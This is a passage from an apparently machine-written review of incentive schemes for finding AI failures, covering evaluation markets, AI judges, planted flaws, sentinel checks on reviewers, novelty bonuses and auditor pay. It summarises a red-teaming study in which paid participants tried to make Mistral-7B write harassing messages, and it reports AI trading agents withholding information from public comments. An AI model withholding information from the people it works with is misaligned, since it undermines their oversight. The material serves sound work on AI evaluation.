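A small ε can require a temperature so high that the better model wins barely more often than the worse one. Suppose two models compete, *b* starts at $100, and one trader holds 5 of the 100 test questions that will settle the market. Under the formula in the proof, the temperature must be about 21 to guarantee that she can't gain more than $1 by withholding. A model that answered every question correctly would then beat a model that answered none only 51% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the better model would win 73% of the time, but the formula would guarantee only that her gain can't exceed about $35. Her real gain from withholding may be far below these limits.

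Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the result becomes less sharp, but point out that the sponsor can still tell directly from the evidence which model is better. In a market settled this way, the collected test questions would probably be more useful than the price.

The settlement rule also suits comparisons between models better than searches for rare failures. If traders submit 100 conversations as evidence on whether a model has a certain failure, and one of them shows it, that conversation proves that the failure exists. But the rule would count the evidence as 99 to 1 against the failure. At a temperature of 0.1, the market would settle on "failure" less than once in 10,000 draws. The sponsor would need a different rule for questions about rare failures.

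The model's largest gap is that it leaves out the cost of finding evidence. Traders start with their evidence, so the result shows that someone who has found a failure would reveal it, but not that anyone would look for one. If the evidence worth $6.9 took ten hours to find, at $50 an hour, nobody would search for it. Assuming the evidence still lowered *b* by a tenth, the sponsor would have to start *b* at about $7,200 to cover that $500, and would risk losing up to $5,000. Hossain and colleagues list the cost of acquiring evidence among their open problems.

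### An AI judge and staked disputes

Traders could also submit false, irrelevant or duplicate evidence. Other traders would be poor judges of it, because they may have money on the outcome. Even someone who hasn't traded yet has a reason to reject good evidence, since accepting it lowers *b* and leaves less for her to earn.

Hossain and colleagues instead propose an AI model as the default judge. It accepts or rejects each submission and gives a reason. Traders then have a limited time to bid for the right to challenge the decision by putting up a stake. The winning bidder writes a counter-argument, and the same judge decides again. If it reverses its decision, the challenger gets the stake back plus a small reward, paid from trading fees. Otherwise, the challenger loses the stake.

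This should discourage frivolous challenges, but it may discourage good ones too. If the stake is $50 and the reward is $20, a challenger needs to be more than 71% sure that the judge will change its verdict to expect a profit, ignoring any effect on her other trades. A nurse might be certain that a conversation shows a dangerous failure and still doubt that she can persuade the judge. The judge may also share the tested model's mistake, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest, and a second look may not correct it. Hossain and colleagues concede that the judge remains a single point of failure, though they expect better models to make fewer errors.

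The definition of high-quality evidence also affects which failures people report. For markets settled by the evidence, Hossain and colleagues suggest scoring a test question by the number of models that fail it divided by the number that pass. With ten models, a question that nine fail scores 9, and a question that one fails scores 0.11. A question that every model fails scores zero, so a trader who found one would earn nothing for it. The sponsor could choose another score, because the proofs require only that the score is never negative and never falls as evidence accumulates.

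When an outside event settles the market, one proposal is to measure the quality of evidence by how far it changes the judge's own forecast. A judge that didn't understand why a local detail mattered would barely change its forecast, and the trader who submitted it would earn little.

### Markets of people

Experiments give some idea of how well prices combine information in practice. Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, analysed laboratory markets where they knew exactly what information traders had. Prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the private information. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, reports that the sample contained 664 markets from five studies.

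Bond (2025), in *How well do financial prices aggregate dispersed information?*, reaches a similar conclusion from real financial prices. He estimates that what a single typical investor knows is much more informative than the price.

Some laboratory markets get better at combining traders' information with practice. In Choo, Kaplan and Zhou's *Intermediaries and Information Aggregation in Fragmented Markets* (2025), traders with different information were split between two markets, and only uninformed intermediaries could trade in both. Prices still came to reflect the combined information, although this took more experience when the intermediaries competed less.

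If evaluation markets behave like those that Page and Siemroth studied, their prices would reflect almost all of the information in an automated evaluator's published results, but less than half of a tester's private knowledge of how a clinic uses a chatbot. An evidence market might reduce this problem by paying the tester to make her knowledge public, but only if the judge recognised its value.

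### Markets of AI agents

Galanis tested whether AI agents can learn from each other's trades. In each market, three agents traded on whether a company's profits would exceed a target, under the logarithmic rule with the equivalent of *b* = 100. The answer depended on three yes-or-no facts. No agent knew all three, but together they always knew enough to settle the question. All the questions were separable, so fully rational traders should have reached the right price in every version.

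He ran 3,500 markets in January 2026 with eight models, then 576 more in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the share of markets that ended within 10 percentage points of the truth.

| Version | When the answer is yes | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two facts are "yes" | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | All three are "yes" | 86.8% | 100% |
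| Hard | All three are "yes" | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | Exactly two are "yes" | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the medium version, one fact was "no", so the last agent knew the answer without having to learn from the others. In the hard version, all three facts were "yes", so agents had to use earlier prices to infer what the others knew. The first agent should have moved the price to 25%, the second to 50% and the third to 100%.

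In the very hard version, each agent knew two of the three facts, and all three facts were again "yes". The first two agents should both have left the price at 50%, and the third should then have moved it to zero. She knew that two facts were "yes". If the fact she couldn't see had been "no", the second agent could have worked out from the first agent's price that exactly two facts were "yes", and would have moved the price to 100%. Since he left it at 50%, she could infer that all three facts were "yes".

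The April models mostly failed to make this inference, but only 10.4% of their very hard markets ended confidently wrong, compared with 30.3% across all twelve January teams. Two thirds of the April markets ended near 50%, a price that gives a developer no information. Galanis compares the models' failure with experiments in which most people manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others know. Models released since April may do better.

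Letting the January agents post public comments didn't measurably improve their prices, and neither did longer trading or a summary of earlier markets. The agents often kept their information out of the comments. Their instructions said a market could last 3, 6 or 9 rounds, and they revealed more in those rounds even when trading was going to continue. The first two agents to trade didn't consistently reveal more on their own last turns, when they had nothing to lose by being honest. Chen and Waggoner's results on timing assume that traders plan ahead, so they may not accurately predict how quickly AI agents like these would reveal a failure.

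## What automated traders do to the reward for new evidence

Even if AI agents reason poorly about each other's trades, they can test a model cheaply and trade on the results before most people start looking. A nurse who knows how her patients use a chatbot then has to decide whether finding out more is still worth her time.

### Why a price can't reveal everything

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) explains why prices can't fully reveal information that is costly to gather. If a share price reflected everything investors had learned, anyone could get that information from the price for free, and investors who paid for research would do no better than those who didn't. Nobody would then pay for research. But if nobody did any research, the price would reveal nothing, and an investor could profit by doing some.

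In their model, some investors pay a cost *c* to learn about an asset's return, while others only watch the price. The supply of the asset also varies at random, so the watchers can't tell whether the price rose because of good news or short supply. Investors keep buying information until both groups do equally well. At that point, the share of the informed investors' knowledge that the price doesn't reveal is

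1 − ρ² = (exp(2*ac*) − 1) / *n*

where ρ is the correlation between the price and what informed investors know, *a* is how strongly investors dislike risk, and *n* is the variation in returns that research can explain divided by the variation it can't. If *n* is 1 and *ac* is 0.05, about 10.5% stays hidden. Halving the cost reduces this to about 5.1%, so cheaper information makes the price more informative. Adding noise doesn't change the share at all as long as only some investors are informed, because it leads just enough others to buy information.

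An evaluation market can reward research without noise because the sponsor has agreed to pay traders who improve the price. Under the logarithmic rule, the first trader to reveal something gets paid even though everyone can read the new price, but the second trader is paid only for improving the price further.

### Foreknowledge and discovery

Some information earns a trader money without helping anyone else. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) distinguishes *foreknowledge* from *discovery*. Foreknowledge is learning early what everyone will eventually learn, such as tomorrow's weather. Discovery is finding something that would stay hidden unless somebody looked for it, such as a property of a material.

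In his main example, everyone owns a claim to 200 units of corn if next year is good and 80 if it is bad. Someone who learns privately that the year will be good can sell her bad-year claims, which only she knows are worthless, and end up with 333 units. Her gain comes entirely from other people. If everyone heard the news at once, prices would adjust and each person would end up with the same corn as before, so the community should pay nothing for it. Early public news is useful only when people can act on it, for example by changing what they produce.

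Suppose a developer will publish its own test results on Friday, and a trader runs the same tests on Wednesday. With *b* at $100, she could earn up to about $69 by moving the price from 50%, but the public gains only if somebody can use the results during the two days before publication. Early knowledge is worth far more if people would otherwise learn of the failure only after it harmed a patient. Finding harmful advice in a language that nobody at the company reads is closer to discovery than running the developer's tests two days early.

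The reward for discovery can also be too large. Hirshleifer points out that an inventor whose patent captured the full benefit of an invention could make even more money by speculating on the prices it would change. Similarly, a searcher who finds an AI failure could trade on it before collecting a bounty.

### What remains after the machine has traded

In the earlier market on "this model has failure F", the price starts at 50%, and a tester whose evidence makes the failure 80% likely expects to earn $19.3. Suppose an automated evaluator trades first and moves the price to 70%.

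Her evidence may overlap with the machine's so much that the two together justify a belief of only 80%. Her expected gain is then

100 × [0.8 × ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3)] = $2.6

If her evidence is independent of the machine's, the two reinforce each other. A price of 70% means odds of 7 to 3. Her test is right 80% of the time, so its result multiplies the odds by four, to 28 to 3, and her belief becomes 28/31, or 90.3%. She expects to gain

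100 × [28/31 × ln((28/31)/0.7) + 3/31 × ln((3/31)/0.3)] = $12.1

These are her gains once she has found evidence that agrees with the machine. Before she runs the test, she also has to consider that the result might disagree with the machine, in which case she earns more. The table also includes a case in which the machine has run a noisy copy of her test, whose result matches hers five times out of six.

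| Machine's evidence | Her gain if she finds signs of the failure | Her gain if she doesn't | Average before testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $19.3 | $19.3 | $19.3 |
| Independent of hers | $12.1 | $23.4 | $16.4 |
| Blurred copy of hers | $2.6 | $53.4 | $11.0 |
| Exact copy of hers | $0 | Can't happen | $0 |

At $50 an hour, the average gain would pay for 23 minutes of her time without the machine, 20 minutes if the machine's evidence is independent, and 13 minutes if that evidence is a blurred copy. The sponsor could raise all these amounts by increasing *b*, but it would then also pay the machine's operator more.

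An evaluator's operator may also misunderstand a clean result. Suppose the evaluator can't detect a certain contextual failure, but the operator treats the clean result as reassuring and lowers the price from 50% to 5%. If a nurse believes the new price, she would expect to earn only $19.9 by establishing for certain whether the failure exists, instead of $69.3 at the old price. If she knows that the evaluator couldn't have found the failure, she still thinks it is 50% likely and would expect to earn $152.4.

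But she could earn $83.0 of that without searching, by moving the price back to 50%. The search itself adds $69.3, the same amount it would have added if the machine had never traded. Under this rule, the extra money from a search depends on how much it reduces the trader's own uncertainty, not on the current price, so a misleading clean result discourages her from searching only if she believes it.

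### Cheap signals that arrive first

The order of trading matters because quick analysis usually comes before careful analysis. In *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness*, Dugast and Foucault (2017) model two signals about an asset. The "raw" signal is available first and is either correct or pure noise. The "processed" signal arrives later and reveals which it was.

When raw signals become cheaper, more people trade on them, so the price is more likely to reflect them before the careful analysts can trade. That leaves the analysts less to earn if the raw signal was correct, though they can profit by correcting the price if it was noise. Cheaper raw signals therefore reduce demand for processed ones, unless the raw signal's chance of being correct is below a threshold that is itself less than one half. They make prices more informative in the short run but can make them less informative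 in the long run. Grossman and Stiglitz found no such harm from cheaper information, but in their model traders all bought the same kind of information and used it at the same time.

Under the logarithmic rule, a machine that trades first reduces the analyst's reward even if its signal is unreliable. Suppose a raw signal is correct 40% of the time and otherwise no better than a coin toss. A careful analyst who trades alone would earn $27.7 on average. If a machine that correctly adjusts for the signal's reliability trades on it first, the machine earns $8.2 on average and the analyst earns $19.5. The sponsor pays the same total in both cases, so the machine's earnings reduce the analyst's by the same amount.

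Stock markets provide some evidence for this effect. Dugast and Foucault cite a finding by Weller that prices contain less information about future earnings where algorithmic traders are more active. Other differences between the stocks could explain this association. In a later model, presented in *Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance* (Dugast and Foucault, 2025), more data improves the best available predictors but can lead people to search less intensively for predictors.

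### Better analysis and private clues

*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) studies what happens when traders get better at analysing public information. All investors in the model can read the same past prices, payouts and economic indicators. Each also receives a private clue, such as a supplier's unexpectedly strong orders. Better AI extracts more from the public record but adds no new facts to it.

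How much an investor's holding changes in response to a clue is

β / (γ*v*)

where β is the weight of the clue in her forecast, γ is her dislike of risk and *v* is the uncertainty left in the forecast. Better public analysis lowers β because the clue tells her less that she didn't already know. It also lowers *v*, which encourages bigger trades. In Shimao's small example, an improvement in public analysis reduces β from 1/2 to 1/5 but *v* only from 1.5 to 1.2, because part of the payoff stays unpredictable whatever she knows. For the same clue, she now buys 1/6 of a share instead of 1/3.

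Random orders from other traders then hide more of her clue. Shimao measures how clearly the price reveals private clues by its *precision*, one divided by the variance of this noise. Precision is proportional to the square of the traders' response, so if every investor responded half as strongly, it would fall to a quarter.

But investors with weaker AI can learn more from the price, because it now reflects public analysis that they couldn't do themselves. Shimao supports these claims with several kinds of evidence.

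| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Proof | When some investors first adopt better analysis, they respond less to their clues and the price reveals those clues less precisely |
| Calculated market | Precision falls from 2.47 to 2.26 at first, and to 2.07 after everyone retrains; a weaker analyst learns 36% more from the price |
| Simulated market of neural networks | The benefit of upgrading falls by 44% as other investors upgrade |
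| Earnings of US companies | Current market data reduces a simple model's forecast error by 0.60% and a richer model's by 0.14% |
| Language models | GPT-6.1 Sol changes its forecast about 6% less than GPT-5.2 does in response to the same private clue |

The proof assumes that an investor gives her clue the same weight in all conditions. Without this assumption, the result can reverse. Shimao constructs a case in which an AI system that treats ordinary and unusual public news differently makes better forecasts, yet precision rises on average. A further proof shows that weaker analysts can learn more from prices even as prices reveal less new information, but it applies only to one type of market in which few investors have upgraded. The neural-network result is an average over three training runs.

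The 44% fall is in the benefit of buying more computing power. It doesn't measure the reward for finding clues, which investors in the model receive free. However, Shimao's formula for the value of extra information also applies to a clue. In the small example, the clue is worth 0.144 units to an investor with weaker analysis and 0.020 to one with stronger analysis, or 86% less. If clues cost money, an investor would have much less reason to buy one after upgrading her analysis.

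The earnings test, which covers 58,807 company-quarters, is consistent with the claim that weaker analysts learn more from prices, although the gains are small for both models. It doesn't compare markets before and after AI trading began, so it can't show that prices now reveal fewer new facts.

The language-model test used 50 cases and a made-up research estimate as the clue. The gap between the models was nearly twice as large when they could also see past stock returns, as the theory predicts. But both models also responded more to the clue when they had these returns, which is hard to explain if public data simply replaces private clues.

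### From shares to AI failures

Not all of this carries over to a market on AI failures. In Shimao's model, when investors trade less on their clues, random orders hide those clues. Under the logarithmic rule, other traders see each change in the price, and a trader who doesn't mind risk moves the price to match her own belief. She therefore still reveals any clue she has in full, but the expected payment may be too small for her to look for one.

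How much the payment for a person's clue falls depends on whether the clue concerns the same thing as the machine's analysis. A red-teamer who repeats well-known attacks mostly duplicates what an automated evaluator can work out from published tests. A nurse's knowledge of her patients may not overlap with the evaluator's analysis at all. Shimao's proof covers only payoffs determined by the condition the clues are about and by unpredictable noise.

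Suppose the payoff in the small example also depended on a second, unrelated factor with a variance of 1, and better analysis removed only the uncertainty about that factor. The weight of her clue would stay at 1/2 while *v* fell from 2.5 to 1.5, so her response would rise from 1/5 of a share to 1/3. Similarly, automated analysis of pattern failures could make a cautious trader more willing to bet on what she knows about a contextual failure.

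The benefit to weaker analysts probably does apply to AI testing. A small hospital that can't afford to test a chatbot could learn from the price what better-equipped testers had concluded. It might then do less testing of its own, but the public loses little if those tests would only have repeated others' work.

### Paying for evidence instead of reports

Traders respond to what the market's rules reward, and sponsors can change those rules. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, argue that researchers should design markets together with the AI agents that trade in them. Among other things, they propose paying for what a piece of evidence adds, after allowing for its cost and duplication. If several copies of one agent agree, they would count as a single source.

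That last rule guards against counting the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did. Without it, three copies of an evaluator that each report an 80% chance of failure could raise the estimate to 98.5%.

Chen and colleagues tested the payment rule in a simulation, with hypotheses written in advance. Each simulated world had up to 60 markets on whether a dataset would be released by a certain day. Each market had an average of three independent sources, and other outlets repeated each source about twice without adding new evidence. The sponsor settled an average of 2.22 markets wrongly per world when it paid a monitoring agent for every report, because the agent submitted the repeats too, and 0.80 when it paid only for new independent evidence.

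Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this result is largely built into the simulation, where processing repeats uses up the effort available for checking answers. The new payment rule barely changed their overall score, which rose from 2.62 to 2.71. The score adds up how much prices improve on the starting forecasts and subtracts half a point for each wrong settlement. The drop in wrong settlements alone should have added about 0.7 points, so the improvement in prices must have shrunk by about 0.6.

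They also had two Claude models read the simulated news and used the models' forecasts to trade for simulated clients. When the sponsor paid for new evidence, clients of the stronger model earned $12.5 more per round than clients of the weaker one. When it paid per report, the difference was only $2.9, which could be due to chance. The payment rule may affect how much a trader gains from better AI. But repeated reports hardly changed either model's forecasts, and the experiment doesn't show why the difference shrank.

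None of this shows that people would search more. All the traders were simulated and were given their private information, so the experiment didn't test whether anyone would make the effort to find it. Chen and colleagues also haven't compared their market with a simpler way of combining forecasts. They think the case for a market is strongest when information is hard to obtain, scattered and held by people with reasons to keep it to themselves, which describes much of what people know about contextual failures.

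Like an evidence market, this payment rule could reward a tester for a useful example even when she barely moves the price. The tester who moves the price from 70% to 80% expects only $2.60 from her forecast, even if her evidence includes the first conversation that shows the developer what to fix. Someone would still have to judge whether that conversation was new.

The sponsor also has to define "new" as more than "not yet reported", or it will pay for failures it would soon have found itself. Suppose it pays $500 for each previously unreported failure, and its own evaluator would have found 95% of them the next day. Only one in twenty would otherwise have stayed hidden, so the sponsor spends $10,000 for each of those. If it ran the evaluator first and paid only for failures the evaluator missed, it would spend $500 for each.

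## Ways of paying people so that they keep searching

Paying only for failures that the evaluator missed saves a sponsor from buying duplicates, but it doesn't help a searcher who suspects that nothing is left to find. Other payment schemes are meant to keep her searching. Most of the support for them comes from mathematical models, though researchers have tested two of them on people.

### Planting a failure on purpose

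A developer can hide a flaw in a test version of its own product and pay whoever finds it. Searchers then know there is something to find, even after an evaluator has found no flaws. The scheme therefore targets premise 2, that machines lower the return to human search.

Gersbach and colleagues analyse this idea for software in their paper on artificial bugs, where one search can find both real and planted flaws. Planted flaws are useful to the developer only for attracting hunters, and Gersbach and colleagues prove that planting one is enough. Suppose the developer plants an easy flaw and a hard one. A dollar of prize money attracts more hunters when offered for the easy flaw, because each hunter is more likely to win it. The developer can therefore move the hard flaw's prize to the easy one without losing hunters.

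Planting flaws reduces the prize the developer has to promise, because a prize for a flaw that certainly exists attracts more people than the same prize for one that may not. It doesn't make searchers cheaper on average, since the expected payout still equals the expected number of searchers times the threshold cost. Planting is therefore worthwhile only if the developer wants more searchers than it could attract by offering its whole budget as a prize for a real flaw. This is more likely when real flaws are valuable or probable, or when the budget is small.

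In one of their examples, converted here into dollars, two hunters each have a search cost equally likely to be anything from zero to $10,000. A real flaw exists half the time, and when it does, each hunter who searches has a 50% chance of finding it. Finding the flaw is worth $20,000 to the developer, which has $5,000 for prizes. The last two rows of the table add a machine that can find easy flaws.

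| Prizes | Chance that each hunter searches | Chance that a hunter finds the real flaw, if it exists | Developer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 for the real flaw | 12% | 12% | $882 |
| $3,404 for the real flaw, $1,596 for a planted one that every searcher finds | 22% | 21% | $1,111 |
| The same, but an outsider's machine always takes the planted prize | 8% | 8% | −$919 |
| $588 for the real flaw, $4,412 for a planted one that is just as hard and that the machine misses | 22% | 21% | $1,111 |

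In the model, the easiest possible planted flaw works best, but a machine would probably find it too. The machine's operator could then collect the prize without looking for the real flaw, and the hunters would search less than if the developer had planted nothing. A harder planted flaw avoids this but uses up most of the budget. If only one hunter in three could find it, $5,000 would attract fewer hunters.

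The developer also has to prove that it planted the flaw, or hunters may suspect that the prize is fictitious. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that the developer publish a sealed description in advance and open it afterwards, or use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the flaw exists without revealing where it is. They also suggest prioritizing reports from people who found the planted flaw as well. But if a machine can find the planted flaw, finding it shows only that someone ran the machine.

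### Hidden checks on paid reviewers

Developers also pay contractors to check an evaluator's verdicts one at a time. Yin, Su and Li study this kind of work in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). Let *p* be the chance that the machine's answer is wrong, *e* the reviewer's effort on a scale from 0 to 1, and *q*(*e*) the chance that she notices and corrects an error. If she earns *R* for each correct answer, her expected profit per item is

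*R* × [1 − *p* + *p* × *q*(*e*)] − *c*(*e*)

where *c*(*e*) is the cost of her effort. Effort earns her money only on the items that the machine got wrong. If the machine is nearly always right, she does best by copying it.

Suppose *q*(*e*) = *e* and effort costs her *e*²/2 dollars, so a full check costs 50 cents. She then chooses *e* = *R* × *p*. To get her to catch half the errors, the developer must pay $5 per correct answer if the machine is wrong 10% of the time, $50 if it is wrong 1% of the time and $500 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Random spot checks don't solve this, because a copied answer nearly always passes them.

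Yin and colleagues also prove that no single payment rule based on accuracy avoids the problem at every error rate. But a developer that knows the rate is 1% could pay about $82 for each batch of 100 items judged without a mistake, which would produce the same effort for about 50 cents an item. The developer would then have to establish the right answer to every item, which is the work it wanted to avoid.

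Their own solution is to add "sentinel" items, for which the developer knows the right answer and deliberately shows the reviewer a wrong one from the machine. She earns a bonus *b* for each one she corrects, but she can't tell which items they are. If a share ρ of the items are sentinels, she chooses her effort so that

ρ × μ(*b*) × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

where μ(*b*) is the value she places on the bonus. The left side is what a little more effort earns her and the right side is what it costs. The machine's error rate doesn't appear. In the example, if she values money at face value, *e* = ρ × *b*. With 5% sentinels and a $10 bonus, she catches half the errors, and the average bonus is 25 cents an item however accurate the machine is.

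That keeps her effort affordable but doesn't make it worthwhile. The bonuses cost $250 per 1,000 items. If the machine errs on 10% of items, she catches 50 errors per 1,000, at $5 each. If it errs on 0.1%, she catches one error in every 2,000 items, and the bonuses for catching it come to $500.

The scheme also has a loophole when the only verdicts are "harmful" and "harmless". In the model, a reviewer changes a verdict only after noticing an error, but in practice she could reverse every verdict without reading anything and collect every bonus, which comes to 50 cents an item. The developer could prevent this by adding an equal number of known items on which the machine is right and deducting $10 whenever she reverses one.

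Reviewers may also learn to recognise the sentinels. Mistakes that people have already corrected are harder to recognise as sentinels than errors the developer invents. If the reviewer thinks the chance that an ordinary item is a sentinel has fallen from 5% to 4%, her effort on it falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If she can recognise every sentinel, she makes no effort on the ordinary items. Contextual failures can be used as sentinels only if somebody has already found some.

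In a simulation based on opinion-poll data, the method cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80%. The simulated reviewers followed the assumed formula or a weaker version of it, so the result doesn't show how real people would respond.

### Bonuses for novelty

Premise 3 assumes that people won't search elsewhere when a machine takes over searching familiar areas. A sponsor could pay them to search elsewhere. Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025), in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, tried this in two experiments on Prolific, in April and July 2025. Their paper is an unfinished draft that reports recruiting 521 and 554 people but elsewhere gives the number of participants only as "over 200".

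Participants had three chats with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and tried to make it write harassing messages. Software immediately scored each reply for harassment, from 0 to 1, and for novelty, meaning how much its content differed from that of the most similar earlier reply. The control group saw only the harassment score and received a bonus proportional to it. The other group saw both scores and received a bonus proportional to harassment multiplied by novelty. In April, novelty ranged from 0 to 1, so this group could earn no more than the control group for the same harassment score. In July, it ranged from 1 to 2, so they earned at least as much.

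The main outcome was also harassment multiplied by novelty, averaged over each person's best reply from each chat. The group paid for novelty scored lower in both experiments (*p* = 0.025 and 0.037). These p-values come from one-sided tests in the opposite direction from the researchers' prediction, and two-sided tests would give roughly 0.05 and 0.07. The group's best replies were significantly less harassing and not significantly more novel.

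The bonus did change where people looked. Their messages were slightly more varied than the control group's and explored different areas, but the model's replies weren't consistently more varied. Rehse and colleagues suggest that participants had similar ideas about what would be novel, so they may have searched the same new areas. The groups didn't differ significantly in the number of messages they sent.

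In April, the sponsor got more novel harassment per euro from the group paid for novelty, partly because the formula paid that group less. In July, it got less per euro. The experiments differ in more than the level of pay, because the July formula rewarded novelty less steeply. Raising a reply's novelty from 0.2 to 0.4 doubled the bonus in April but increased it by only a sixth in July.

The novelty bonus might work better if replies had to meet a minimum standard. Among replies above a minimum level of harassment, those from the group paid for novelty were consistently more novel. Rehse and colleagues also suggest having people look for new areas, then try to produce failures there.

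These participants did not compete with a machine, but a sponsor could measure novelty by comparing each reply with a machine's finds as well as with other replies. The measure would still be poor at identifying failures that depend on context, because a dose that is dangerous at only one clinic reads much like a safe one.

### Paying auditors unless they miss something

A government that pays for audits of AI companies may not be able to tell how carefully an auditor has looked. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) find that paying auditors for each unsafe company they catch does not solve this problem in their model. An auditor chooses between a thorough audit, which detects unsafe behaviour 60% of the time, and a cheap one, which never does. The thorough audit costs one unit more. AI companies see which audit the auditor has chosen, and in the cases that matter they behave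 safely only when the audit is thorough. A thorough auditor therefore catches no one and loses one unit. Auditors then switch to cheap audits, and companies behave unsafely again.

The alternative, which they call "vigilant incentives", is to pay every auditor an amount *g* and take it back if evidence shows that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. Unlike a bounty, this also pays for careful work that finds nothing. Thorough auditing is worthwhile if

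*g* > *k* / (1 − *d*²)

where *k* is the extra cost of a thorough audit and *d* is the cheap audit's detection rate. The rate is squared because two companies compete, and an auditor who faces two unsafe companies has to catch both to keep the payment.

*g* has to exceed 1 if the cheap audit detects nothing, 1.33 if it detects half of unsafe behaviour, and 5.3 if it detects 90%. The cheap audit could be automated, so better automation would make it more expensive to keep auditors thorough. A thorough audit would also add less.

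The scheme works only if thorough audits deter companies. With *g* at 1.2, an auditor would expect to lose 0.57 by being thorough (1.2 × 0.6² − 1) if companies stayed unsafe anyway. The government must also have its own way of discovering what auditors missed, because it won't take back money over harm in a language that none of its staff read.

Auditors may refuse work that exposes them to large losses, so their pay must also cover that risk. Combining the two kinds of reward doesn't help. In Bova and colleagues' simulations, the market for thorough audits collapsed when 20% of the incentive money went to rewards for catching companies, though it survived at 10%. They don't extend this warning to ordinary bug bounties, which companies fund themselves and normally lead to repairs instead of punishment. The warning would apply if a regulator began punishing companies for what bounty hunters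 found.

### Searching first, or searching elsewhere

If people search before they read the machine's report, a clean result can't discourage them from searching. They also form their own view of the evidence, which makes it easier to avoid the radiologists' mistake of counting the same evidence twice.

There is little direct evidence on how to pay people so that they keep searching. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, cite a finding that people show less brain activity when they use AI immediately than when they work alone first, but brain activity doesn't measure how well they search. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes Lu and Tomlin's analysis of sales forecasting, in which a prediction machine can reduce managers' own effort. A company then has to weigh the value of showing managers the prediction against the loss of effort.

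The main drawback of having people search before they see the machine's results is duplicated work. Suppose the machine finds half the failures, and the developer keeps its report sealed until the bounty hunter finishes and pays her $2,000 bounty even for duplicates. She searches each target for 13.9 hours, and she and the machine together find 87.5% of the failures, at an average payment of $1,500. If the developer publishes the machine's finds first, they still find 87.5%, but the average payment falls to $750.

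For the extra $750, the developer gets an independent second search, which it can use to estimate how many failures remain. In the illustration with 100 failures, the machine found 73 and people found 48, including about 36 that the machine also found. The machine therefore found about 76% of what people found. If it also found 76% of all failures, there would be about 96 in total. This estimate is below the true 100 because contextual failures are harder for both to find. The developer can get this kind of estimate from a sample of targets without duplicating the whole search.

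On the remaining targets, it could assign people to the kinds of failure the machine doesn't cover. Suppose the people in that illustration had divided their time equally between the two kinds of failure and now spend it all on contextual ones. If doubling the time raises the share of contextual failures they find from 40% to 64%, the total value found rises from 162 to about 204, even though they no longer find the four pattern failures that the machine missed.

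Assigning people to search where the machine is weak requires somebody to know where that is. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Bastani and Cachon, who argue that human oversight costs less when an AI system is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others. They also find that a company may rationally prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. Although a developer can't assign anyone to an unknown kind of failure, it can assign people to a language or a hospital that its evaluator has never covered.

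A sponsor can also pay extra for independent work where the machine is unsure. In Holstein and colleagues' model, a person accepts the machine's answer whenever its chance of being right is at least

*P* − λ / (γ + β)

where *P* is her own chance of being right, λ the cost of her effort, γ the reward for a right answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose she would be right 90% of the time, effort costs her 1 penny, a right answer earns 6 pence and a wrong one costs nothing. She will accept any machine that is right at least 73% of the time. A bonus of λ/*P*, or 1.1 pence, for being right on her own would remove the temptation.

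One experiment tested bonuses for being right without relying on the machine. Each of 180 people classified 30 distorted images, and all three groups could earn at most £1.80. The first group got 6 pence for each right answer. The second got 3 pence, plus 3 more if they were right independently of the machine. The third also got 3 pence, plus 6 more for being right independently on images where the machine had low confidence. This targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved accuracy, while the bonus on every image led people to chase the extra money in ways that hurt their performance. For AI testing, the targeted bonus has the same weakness as automating the confident cases, because an evaluator may confidently pass a contextual failure.

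### Payments for each role of the machine

The machine's role affects which of these schemes is likely to work.

| Role | What discourages careful searching | Payments that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A clean result, or an answer that is easy to copy | Sentinel items for reviewers; paid searches before the report on a sample of targets |
| Rival | The machine takes the easy prizes | Assigned areas that the machine doesn't cover; a planted failure that it can't find |
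| Tool | People with the same tool find the same failures, and auditors can run it instead of looking further | A novelty bonus with a minimum standard of harm; audit fees that the sponsor can take back |
| Judge | Invalid reports use up the budget, or the judge rejects unusual findings | Deposits on reports; regular tests of the judge |

Deposits can separate careful hunters from people who send reports in bulk. Oyama and colleagues cite the bounty platform Cantina, which has rules for deposits on submissions. In the earlier example, the man who sent AI-written reports made an average of $15 per report, though only 1% were valid. If he had to pay a $20 deposit on each report and got it back only for valid ones, he would lose about $5 per report. The careful hunter, half of whose reports were valid, would still make $190 per report, down from $200.

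A deposit makes the judge's mistakes more expensive for hunters, who would lose the deposit as well as the bounty when the judge rejects a valid report. The sponsor can measure how often this happens by adding known valid findings to the judge's queue, including contextual findings that people in the affected community have confirmed.
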